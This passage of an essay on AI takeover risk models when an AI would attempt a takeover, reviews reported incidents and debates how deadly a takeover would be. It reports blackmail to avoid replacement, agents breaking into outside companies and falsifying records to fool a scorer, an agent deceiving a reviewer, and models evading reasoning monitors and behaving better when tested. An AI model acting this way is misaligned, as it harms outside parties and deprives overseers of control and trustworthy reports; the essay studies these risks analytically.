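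A direct offer of resources works best on a system with diminishing returns. If people raise their offer from 5 to 20 per cent of all resources, the AI with proportional value needs a 20 per cent chance of success before it attempts a takeover, while the AI with diminishing returns needs 84 per cent. But the AI has to believe the offer. If the second AI thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that people will keep their promise, and expects nothing otherwise, the larger offer is worth 0.42 to it. A guaranteed 5 per cent would be worth 0.525, so people may do better to make a smaller promise that they can be relied on to keep.

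### Acting before it is too late

The example assumed that a peaceful AI would keep its 5 per cent. A real system might expect its developer to replace it with a newer model that has different goals. Suppose it sees a 90 per cent chance of being replaced before it receives anything. Peace is then worth only 0.005 to the AI with proportional value, which would attempt a takeover with a 1 per cent chance of success. The AI with diminishing returns would need only about a 5 per cent chance instead of 52.5. The AI with proportional value and an aversion of 0.5 would still need a 50.5 per cent chance, down from 55, so an aversion to seizing power still restrains a system that expects little from peace.

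Replacement also affects when a system acts. Suppose it has a 20 per cent chance of success now and would have a 60 per cent chance in a year, but there is an 80 per cent chance that its developer will replace it first. Waiting would cut its overall chance of success to 12 per cent, so it does better to act now. If the chance of replacement were only 50 per cent, waiting would give it a 30 per cent chance of success, and it would do better to wait. Frequent replacement may therefore lead to more attempts while making each one less likely to succeed. If the new model shares the old one's goals, however, the old one loses little by being replaced and may leave the attempt to its successor.

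A rival AI can create a similar pressure, because a system that would have been satisfied with its peaceful share may expect to lose it if the rival takes over first. People can face the same pressure. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* warns that several militaries could start a very destructive war, and that one of them might do so if it believed that an AI, or a person controlling one, would soon be able to take over. This could happen even if the belief was mistaken.

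## Reading the behaviour of present systems

No AI system can take over the world yet, so researchers can only observe smaller choices, such as whether a model breaks a rule to reach its goal, and whether it still does so when it has reason to think the harm is real. These choices matter to the default argument because a takeover would involve the same kind of conduct on a far larger scale. But a model may cheat and deceive without wanting to rule anyone. Good behaviour is also inconclusive, because a model that wants to rule may behave perfectly while it is weak.

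### The blackmail experiments

The best-known early evidence came from staged scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright et al., 2025), an Anthropic study, gave 16 models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Models from every major developer sometimes threatened to expose him, although nobody had suggested it. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 per cent of runs.

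The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, and a real inbox would seldom contain a secret so useful for blackmail. A critic can reasonably say that the model was only continuing a story it recognised as fiction, but one variant of the experiment counts against this. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, and it blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was a test. If the model had only been continuing a story, we would expect it to misbehave more when it thought the situation was fictional. The results also suggest that models behave better when they think someone is testing them, which makes reassuring test results harder to interpret.

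Later models have done better on tests like these, and the Anthropic study that Infobae described shows that retraining can help. But the blackmail scenario is now famous and developers train against such behaviour, so a good score on it is weaker evidence than it would have been in 2025. The incidents of 2026 are more informative because nobody designed them to produce misconduct and the victims were real.

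### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

The fullest account of the July incident is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires an agent to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret text. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on the public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

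ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. The agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. Within hours they worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and fail any agent that had not obtained its flag in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face hoping to find data that would show how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. METR concludes that fooling the scorer seems to have mattered more to them than stealing answers.

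Hundreds of agents broke into a company to get around a check that they wrongly expected the scorer to make. OpenAI had not included that check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had. Their goal was trivial, but in pursuing it they sought information, wider access and control over the process that judged them. Instrumental convergence predicts this sort of behaviour, and nobody had asked the agents to seek any of those things.

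The agents' attitude to the attack is also troubling. METR found that they recognised it as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research and because they tended to help their peers. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent took part, though some perhaps only briefly. One agent refused because it considered the activity malicious, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a forum version of the investigation.

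The agents may have joined so readily for a more mundane reason. A researcher told METR that their training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases, and they may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. METR did not investigate this, but it would explain why some agents risked failing their own tasks in experiments that could only benefit the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to do that. Others were more selfish. One prepared a risky experiment but abandoned it after deciding that the experiment had more than a 10 per cent chance of spoiling the agent's own result.

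Some agents also falsified parts of their records. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and written reasoning. All the cases it found were small trials. When agents explained their interest in tampering, they wanted to deceive the automated scorer, not people.

METR's account has important gaps. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read most of them. They noticed no lies in its analysis but are not confident they would have, and they suspect it described the agents too charitably. Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *AI #185* that OpenAI had not disclosed an earlier "Wiki Incident", which he thinks changes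 how to interpret the timeline.

### How close this came to a takeover attempt

Christiano thinks the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would (Christiano and Wiblin). In Wiblin's summary, it lacked two further steps: the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome, and they did not aim to take over completely. Christiano worries that the same thing could happen with a much stronger model. He told Patel, in Mowshowitz's paraphrase, that humanity might find it hard to recover, because a company could be unable to afford to undo what its agents had done.

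The reason the two elements were missing affects how reassuring their absence is. The agents' obstacle was a piece of scoring software, so people were hardly in their way. When Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, some of those still running reported that their access had stopped working. One mistook the lockout for an overloaded server and decided to wait. These responses show little resistance, but many of the agents, including all eleven that METR's analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators, had stopped running by early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine. Nobody knows how the group would have responded if people had tried to stop it at its height.

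We also don't know whether the agents would have stopped once they had what they wanted, because they never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period METR studied. This matters a great deal for the comparison with takeover, because an agent that wanted one good score could stop there, while one like Cohen's, which wants to secure its reward permanently, would have reason to continue. Mowshowitz accepts that an incident could grow from control of the grading process into control of the world, but he doubts that many people believe this. He also lists several milder outcomes: an AI might collect its reward and lose interest in the computers it had captured, it might hold back because of the consequences, or people might notice in time.

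One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident a major warning shot and says it might be the last. A reader of that post suggests more simply that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do so. The default argument doesn't require machines to want power for its own sake, as Omohundro's chess program showed, so this simpler reading doesn't rebut it, though people often present it as a rebuttal. The reading is still reassuring, because if the agents cared only about tasks that end within days, they would not meet Carlsmith's condition about how far ahead a system's goals must reach.

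### When people are in the way

An incident at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) came closer to the first element that Christiano found missing. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve security challenges on simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

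One Mythos 5 agent carried out most of the actions in a single sustained effort. It used its fake identities to pressure the reviewer who had to approve its malicious code for a public software project. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The reviewer refused to approve the code, and AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

This agent tried to deceive a person who stood between it and its goal. No agent attacked AISI's own systems or tried to break out of its test environment, so this was not a struggle with the people in charge. But it weakens the hope that present models don't think of people as obstacles. Perhaps the Hugging Face agents didn't think of people that way only because nobody was in their way.

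The programmer Simon Willison writes that attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising" given open internet access and the filters being off. AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled the behaviour. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution. But in other runs agents behaved this way even though they had the instructions to solve it properly.

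Willison's point matters a great deal for estimating how often such attacks will happen in ordinary use, where the filters are on, but much less for the claim about a system able to take over. A filter blocks an action but doesn't change what the model would do without the filter, and a system that could take over could presumably get around filters.

The possibility of role-play is harder to dismiss. AISI cannot say when its agents understood that their actions were real. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's examination of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but an error had left them connected. In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they thought those targets were part of a simulation.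 It has since concluded that the models' statements did not justify such strong claims about what they believed.

Anthropic changed its mind largely because of Mythos 5, which had published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Researchers then restarted it from various points in the transcript and gave it clearer evidence that the internet was real. This made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding history were much more likely to conclude that it came from a real system. The model was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm if the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answer.

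Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that Mythos 5 interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing. People do this too, and it doesn't require a secret plan. But the model had good evidence that the situation wasn't a game, so "it thought it was a game" is a poor excuse.

The excuse is more plausible for other models. Claude Opus 4.7 had identified its target as a real company but assumed the exercise covered that company, because it had the same name as the fictional target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic thinks this may have been luck, since the model carried on in most reruns.

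Anthropic found no sign in any of the four incidents that a model had coordinated with others, tried to evade oversight or pursued a goal beyond its assigned task. This is good evidence for the narrow reading, although Anthropic has a commercial interest in that reading and had not yet examined one of the four in depth. METR has agreed to investigate all four independently.

### Newer models

Anthropic also rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models behaved this way only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. The improvement is probably real, but we cannot tell how much of it would carry over to a real network.

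Tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have given mixed results. In a simulation covering 54,218 tasks, it received 34 serious misconduct flags, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also describes Astra as less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. But in September AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models. With OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, Astra did so in 29.2 per cent of runs and Sol in 6.3 per cent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

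These findings are compatible. Astra's 34 flags are about one in every 1,600 tasks, and most of those tasks presumably offered little reason to misbehave, whereas AISI tested the model in a situation where an attack would help it. A model can become more reliable on average while becoming more willing, or more able, to break the rules when it has something to gain. An opportunity to take over would be an extreme case of having something to gain, so AISI's result is more relevant to the default argument than the average is. But a simulated attack on a software project is still very far from a takeover.

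Anthropic's September 2026 system card, a document companies publish with a new model, rates the risk from misalignment as "low". This is a reasonable judgement for the models it covers, because the incidents were narrow and Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviours involved. METR had reached a similar view of the mid-July models.

The rating is much weaker evidence about future systems, because the risk a model poses depends on its abilities as well as its inclinations. A model that would attack the wrong target in 30 per cent of difficult cases poses little risk of catastrophe if it can only break into poorly defended companies. A successor with the same inclinations that could defeat a national government's defences should be rated far worse. The tests behind such ratings can also miss problems. Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning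 of misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most worrying behaviour of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, appeared only in monitored internal use, after Anthropic had completed a special 24-hour review.

### Why good behaviour is weak evidence

A test result is informative only if a badly motivated model would probably have produced a different one. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model would take over if it could. A well-motivated model passes her test 99 per cent of the time. If a badly motivated one would pass only 30 per cent of the time, a pass should lower her estimate from 20 to about 7 per cent. But if it can usually recognise the test and passes 95 per cent of the time, a pass should lower her estimate only to about 19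 per cent. Repeating the test won't help much if the model recognises it every time.

Models are getting good at working out where they are. In April, an agent that AISI had placed in a sealed test environment identified AISI by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators, despite precautions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on cases where the model reasons about how it will be graded. OpenAI revised the card six days after publication to stress that an absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

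A model that didn't recognise the test might still behave well because misbehaving would not benefit it. In the earlier numerical example, an evaluator could not have told the five AIs apart by their behaviour while their chance of success was 1 per cent. To learn more, she would have to convince a model that it had a good chance of seizing something valuable, which is harder to do with more capable models.

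Reading a model's written reasoning partly avoids this problem. The Hugging Face agents discussed their cheating at length and seem to have assumed that the scorer would not look at their thoughts. METR suggests they may have been this open because OpenAI tries to avoid training on such reasoning, so that models have less reason to censor it. METR describes the agents' motives in these records as getting a passing score and helping other agents. This is some evidence that the models had no hidden ambition to rule, and probably better evidence than a high score on a behavioural test.

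The method may not keep working. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade monitors that read their reasoning, mostly in tests where researchers instructed them to try. Mythos 5 defeated a similar monitor without being instructed to. When Anthropic ran its new offline monitors on the transcript, the monitors concluded that nobody was at risk because the model had insisted it was in a simulation.

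The opposite error is to dismiss good behaviour as pretence and treat every bad act as proof that an AI would seize control. No observation could weaken that view. Bad behaviour needs as much scrutiny as good behaviour. If a model with only an average wish to finish its work would also have attacked Hugging Face when faced with an impossible task and many eager collaborators, we learn a lot about that wish from the attack but little about any desire for control.

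### What would change the estimate

The most worrying new observation would be an agent that kept acquiring access after it had secured its score or finished its task. That would suggest a goal beyond the task, which the incidents so far have not shown. Resistance to people would also be strong evidence for concern, for example if agents worked together to stop an operator from shutting them down when they had every reason to think the situation was real. So would misconduct that became more common as the odds of success improved, because Bostrom's treacherous turn predicts that pattern, whereas ordinary carelessness would appear whatever the odds.

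Confidence in the default argument should fall if models repeatedly turn down valuable opportunities to break the rules when they believe the situation is real and nobody will find out. It should fall further if they keep doing so as they become more capable, and if their internal workings show no sign that they have recognised a test.

Finding the causes of the 2026 incidents would help too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants such inquiries to answer, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address its causes. Suppose OpenAI traced the attack to impossible tasks and training in collaboration, changed both, and found that agents stopped attacking outsiders even in situations unlike those in training. That would suggest the attack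 came from a fault that engineers can find and repair. If the behaviour returned in a subtler form, the default argument would be stronger.

Another perfect score on the blackmail test should hardly change anyone's mind, because a badly motivated model would probably get one too. Nor should another break-in by an agent with an impossible task and no filters, because after July both sides expect it.

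## Judging what a takeover would mean for people

A takeover need not kill anyone, but most of the public argument is about extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). People often call such a figure "p(doom)", a term they use loosely. A reader of Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* asked whether it meant the chance of a misaligned AI, of everyone dying, or of any bad outcome. These chances can differ a great deal. Whether people would survive a takeover is also a separate question from whether AI rule would be bad for the survivors.

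### How a takeover could kill people

Many people could die in the struggle for control. An AI only slightly stronger than its opponents might have to carry out threats before they gave in, or kill many potential enemies to keep power. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, adds that failed attempts could also kill many people, for example if one of several rogue AIs released a pandemic. A much stronger AI could win with few deaths, and it might want human allies for a while.

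An AI that had already won might kill people to remove a threat. Soares points out that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them forever. Christiano replied that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to well below one in a billion. Another participant added that several superintelligent guards for every person would take very little of that civilisation's resources. The threat is therefore a strong motive when an AI has barely won but becomes a weak one once the AI is secure.

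People could also die as an unintended side effect of industry. People now use about 20 terawatts of power, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If machines running on nuclear fusion doubled energy use every year, then after a little more than nine years they would give off a tenth as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. The planet would have to warm by six or seven degrees to radiate the extra heat into space. Two years later the warming would be more than 20 degrees. Christiano considers a climate ruined by rapid industrialisation a much more plausible cause of death than machines that enclose the Sun.

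Finally, an AI might have preferences about people that are as bad for them as indifference. Humans appear throughout its training, so it could end up wanting to rewire them to approve of everything it does. Greenblatt counts this as death if it turns people into someone else without their consent. He thinks such preferences are unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of people now alive.

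### The physical difficulty of killing everyone

In 2025 researchers at RAND, an American research institute, examined how an AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely spread.

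The hypothesis held for nuclear weapons. Even if an AI fired all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand could eventually repopulate the Earth. But the team concluded that a combination of diseases could probably kill almost everyone, though the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Releasing a few hundred megatons of certain industrial gases, which trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. That is less than the mass of plastic that people produce each year.

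Vermeer's team thinks that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to aim at it, control the necessary weapons or factories, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running without human support once society collapsed. These are serious obstacles while people still run the world. After a takeover, the AI would already control the factories and would have nobody to hide from. It could also spend centuries finding the last inhabited islands.

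The AI would then lack only the aim of killing everyone, and it might cause extinction even without that aim if its growing industry heated the planet. Vermeer says that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident, but they all involve an AI using roughly today's weapons and industry. The study is therefore good evidence that an AI would find it hard to exterminate people who could still resist, but weak evidence that people would be safe under its rule. It is no evidence that takeover is hard, because taking over only requires making people give in. The study also didn't examine whether an AI would try to kill everyone.

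Killing everyone too early could destroy the AI as well. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that wiped out a society like today's would probably doom itself, presumably because nobody would be left to run the power stations. The biophysicist Gregory Stock, in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, thinks an AI would want to keep people because they are cheap and useful. They already build its server farms and mine its rare earths.

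But this protection might last only until machines can replace people. In Stock's own sketch of how an AI could get rid of people, the AI waits a hundred years while they build robots that can do every job and let AI systems run everything else. Then it turns itself off, and the world goes dark. Stock does not believe in such doomsday scenarios.

### What it would cost to spare people

Once an AI is secure and no longer needs human labour, whether people survive depends on how much it would have to give up to keep them alive and whether it cares about them at all. Soares argues that a completely indifferent AI would kill everyone. He recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of the biosphere releases about ten times the energy that sunlight brings to it in a day. The AI could take both this energy and the Sun's, and if it enclosed the Sun to collect all its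 light, the Earth would freeze.

Christiano replied that Soares should have asked how much the AI would gain. By Soares's own figure, all life on Earth is worth about ten days of the sunlight that falls on it. Christiano guesses that keeping the planet habitable would delay the AI's expansion by closer to a month than a year. He puts the total gain from killing people at between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's eventual resources. For example, if an AI expects to use the stars for ten billion years, a month's delay is about eight trillionths of that time.

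Yudkowsky agrees that the price is tiny but says that this does not help. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he answers people who expect AIs to leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. The Earth's radius r is about 6.4 million metres, and its distance d from the Sun is about 150 billion metres. The Earth catches the light that falls on a disc of area πr², while the Sun's output spreads over a sphere of area 4πd². The Earth's share is therefore

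πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or 4.5 parts in ten billion. An AI that built a shell around the Sun and left a gap for the Earth would give up that share of its income. The same share of the 170 billion dollars owned by Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is about 77 dollars. Arnault could easily afford to send you 77 dollars, but he has no reason to, so he doesn't. He would be unlikely to do so even if he spent his money at random. He could make only about 2.2 billion payments of that size, and there are far more things than that to spend 77 dollars on.

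Yudkowsky argues that the theory of gains from trade doesn't show that people could keep the sunlight they need by working for an AI, because the theory assumes that both parties go on existing. Suppose a town's work is worth 5 dollars a day to an AI, and the sunlight the town needs is worth 77 dollars. The AI gains more by hiring the townspeople than by leaving them idle, but it gains most by taking the sunlight. Similarly, horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was no longer always worth the cost of their hay.

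An AI with modest wants might not collect that much sunlight. But Yudkowsky expects companies to replace an AI that does little with one that does more, because the second would be more profitable. Even a lazy AI might build a hard-working successor to save itself effort. This part of his argument is less secure than the arithmetic, since it depends on predictions about what companies and AIs will do. Still, if several AIs hold power, one ambitious AI is enough to start a rapid expansion, unless the others stop it.

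Yudkowsky says the comparison with Arnault refutes only the inference that the Earth would be safe because the solar system is so large, though critics often take it to prove more. An AI that cared about people could keep them alive with little sunlight. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Yudkowsky and Christiano therefore agree that sparing people would take few resources, but they disagree about how likely an AI is to want to.

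### Whether a little concern would be enough

Christiano thinks most human societies would spend more than a trillionth of their resources, about 100 dollars a year for all of humanity, on any of many causes, such as preserving the environment, helping aliens, or honouring gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be similarly messy. Since sparing people would take so few resources, even a faint preference for or against them would matter more than the resources. He knows of no plausible account of an AI's psychology that would let us be confident it had no such preference.

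In a podcast interview published as *Transcript*, Yudkowsky grants that a very slight concern for people would save them, but he thinks it is as hard to produce as complete concern. He compares it to a computer that runs Windows 11 only a tiny fraction of the time, which still requires somebody to write all of Windows 11. The comparison is fair if concern for people is one intricate thing that developers must get exactly right. That may be true of a wish to give people flourishing lives, but it is less plausible for a willingness to leave them alone. A commenter on Soares's post suggests that an AI trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of other beings. It would then leave existing people alone without wanting to help them or create more.

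An AI that cared slightly about people might also do them no good. Soares finds it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something rather like humans, but expects it to produce an improved imitation of them. Similarly, people who preserve a forest might want to change it deeply, for example to stop its animals from suffering.

A reader of Greenblatt's notes gives an example of how slight concern for people could be enough to save them. He imagines an AI that loses one point for every living person it kills and gains 1,000 points for every star it uses. Killing all eight billion people would lose it as many points as it could gain from eight million stars, so it leaves the Earth and the Sun alone. But he puts the chance of something like this at only about 1 per cent. If an AI that took over had picked up any concern for people, he thinks it would nearly always satisfy that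 concern with something like crude simulated humans who praise its work all day.

An AI that cared nothing for people might still spare them if someone else would reward it for doing so. Greenblatt suggests that it might later meet aliens who wanted humanity to survive. Christiano suggests that people elsewhere could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and reward those that behave kindly. An AI that could not rule out being in such a simulation would then have a reason to be kind. Soares says that one theory behind such bargains, which concerns cooperation between beings that never meet, has always seemed like "mumbojumbo" to him. Greenblatt takes these bargains seriously but considers it insane to depend on them.

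An AI may care about people but too little to save them. If saving them meant a month's delay, an impatient AI might regard that as a real loss. Greenblatt also observes that human organisations almost never act on very small priorities unrelated to the rest of their work, even when doing so would take few resources. An AI might likewise slightly favour keeping people alive but never act on it.

The worst case for people is a race between AIs. Suppose two AIs each own half of all industry, and each half doubles in size every month. If one of them stops growing for a month to protect the Earth, its share of industry falls from a half to a third. It loses a third of its share, whereas a secure ruler would lose only eight trillionths of its future from the same delay. Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares is more pessimistic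 overall, but his view is more reassuring on this point because he expects a single AI to win too quickly for a long struggle over resources. Some critics hope a balance of power among AIs will prevent a takeover, but it could make one deadlier.

### How many would die

Greenblatt puts numbers on these considerations, assuming misaligned AIs have taken over. He thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that the AIs will have at least a slight reason to keep people alive, and about a 20 per cent chance that a slight reason would not be enough. The chance that such a reason exists and is enough is 0.85 × 0.8, or about 70 per cent. He also gives a 30 per cent chance that the AIs will have a much stronger motive, for which they would use more than a thousandth of their resources. This slightly raises the chance that people survive.

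| Cause of death | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | About 30 per cent of people on average | 15 per cent |
| AIs that want people dead or transformed | An 8 per cent chance that many die | 4 per cent |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | About 25 per cent of people on average | 5 per cent |

Together these come to about a 25 per cent chance of extinction. In the other 75 per cent of cases, about 35 per cent of people die on average, which adds roughly another 25 percentage points, so he expects about half of all people to die. This is an average over outcomes ranging from almost no deaths to the death of everyone, not a prediction that half will live.

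Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he first gave a 50 per cent chance that AIs would kill more than 99 per cent of people after a takeover. He later cut this to about 20 per cent after rethinking the arguments, not because of any experiment. The difference between 25 and 40 per cent therefore deserves little weight, but a reader can reasonably doubt anyone who claims near-certainty in either direction. Greenblatt's estimates also assume that a takeover has happened. If he is right, Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent for extinction implies a chance of takeover above 40 per cent, unless extinction comes about in some other way.

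Christiano and Greenblatt both say that the exact share of deaths hardly affects how worried they are. One participant in the debate objects that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who ends up with the stars. He thinks that telling them they will almost certainly die is misleading if it isn't true. He is right, and the evidence falls far short of supporting the certainty in the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But a one in two chance of dying is little comfort. Christiano told his Toronto audience, in a lecture he published with Wiblin, that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room.

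### Living under AI rule

People could survive a takeover in very different conditions. An AI that cared only slightly about people might boil the oceans and keep humans in a shelter. It might scan their brains and run them as software. Greenblatt thinks this could take around a trillionth of the AI's resources, while preserving the Earth might take up to a billionth. But a tiny share of an enormous total can still be large. The Milky Way gives off as much light as tens of billions of Suns, so a billionth of that light would give people the output of a few dozen Suns.

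Christiano thinks people in that position would have grounds for complaint, because they would have lost their sovereignty and self-determination. Many people value a say in their common affairs for its own sake, as colonies did when they sought independence from rulers who might have governed them competently. The loss also matters for a practical reason, which is that people who cannot remove their ruler depend on its preference for protecting them and cannot influence that preference for as long as the ruler lasts. If the preference is slight, the ruler may stop protecting them as soon as doing so takes more resources.

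The best reply to the claim that everyone would lose is that most people have little say in how the world works today. A prisoner in a labour camp might live far better under a kind AI than under her own government, and she would lose no political power because she has none. She is a real exception, but the AI would have to care about her a good deal, and Greenblatt thinks an AI is less likely than not to care enough about people to spend even a thousandth of its resources on them. An AI that gave weight to what people want would also have had a reason not to seize control against their will.

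### AI as humanity's successor

Some thinkers would not regard the end of human rule as a loss. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner, discussed what he calls succession. He reasons that nobody speaks for humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will in time gain resources and power. According to Web Directions' *Richard Sutton*, a summary of the interview, he considers this transition inevitable and potentially positive. In his view, living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, while people who design minds would understand them and could change them deliberately.

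Even if Sutton is right that succession is inevitable, that does not make it good. Death is inevitable too, and people still try to delay it. His argument is also weaker as a prediction than it looks, because governments can agree to ban something without sharing a single point of view. The understanding he describes would be an advantage only if developers had it, and they do not understand today's models that well.

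A defender of succession needs two further premises to show that it would be good. The first is that the successors' lives would have value. Winning a war or running a factory requires skill at planning, but whether an AI with that skill has experiences is a separate question. If it has none, it could fill the galaxy with industry and nobody would be there to enjoy it. The second premise is that the successors would want something worth having. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence does not guarantee this, and a conscious AI might still devote itself to calculating the decimals of pi. The takeover would also be evidence about the successors' values, since they would have seized power from the people who made them.

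Even if both premises are true and the AIs are wiser and happier than we are, a defender of succession has almost no reason to want living people dead or ruled against their will. If sparing them takes less than a billionth of the successors' resources, nearly all the value the defender hopes for would still exist. Waiting until people had learned which machines were conscious and had agreed to a handover would also sacrifice very little, since a century is a hundred-millionth of ten billion years. The argument for succession may therefore be a reason to let worthy machines inherit most of the universe, but it is a poor reason to accept a takeover by whichever machines can carry one out.

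### Denying that the outcome is a catastrophe

Thorstad lists several positions that would reject the last premise of Carlsmith's argument, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, though he does not rely on any of them himself. One is the idea of wiser successors, for which he cites work by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg and by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill on the possibility that posthuman beings would be wiser and more numerous than we are. The other positions do not depend on what AIs are like.

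Jan Narveson and Johann Frick hold that we do not make the world better by creating people who would have happy lives. A couple who decide against having a child have not wronged the child, however happy it would have been, because there is no child. On this view, if a ruling AI let everyone live out their lives in comfort but allowed no more births, the billions of people who were never born would have lost nothing. Many philosophers who fear extinction care mainly about those billions, so if this view is right, most of what they count as the loss is not a loss.

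It does not remove the loss to the living. If eight billion people have an average of 40 years left, a takeover that killed them all would take 320 billion years of life from them. Even in the gentle version, people who wanted children or grandchildren would have grounds for complaint, as would anyone whose work was meant for later generations.

David Benatar goes further and argues that coming into existence is always a harm, because every life contains suffering and nobody misses the pleasures of a life that never starts. If he is right, a takeover that prevented future births would spare our descendants a great deal of harm. But this argument, too, is about starting lives, which Benatar distinguishes from continuing them, and he allows that death is usually bad for the person who dies. His view also gives no reason to trust the AI. If suffering matters most, an AI that filled the galaxy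 with conscious machines might create far more of it than our descendants would have endured.

### Comparison with a human dictator

A small group of people might also use obedient AI to seize control of the world, and this could be worse than rule by the AI itself. People who seize power tend to be ruthless, and human rulers have tortured opponents out of revenge or for pleasure. An AI with strange goals might neglect people or remove them, but it would have less reason to be cruel. Evolution often favored selfishness in our ancestors when they could get away with it, whereas developers try to reward models for being patient and honest. A very capable AI would presumably make fewer blunders than a dictator who ignored advice.

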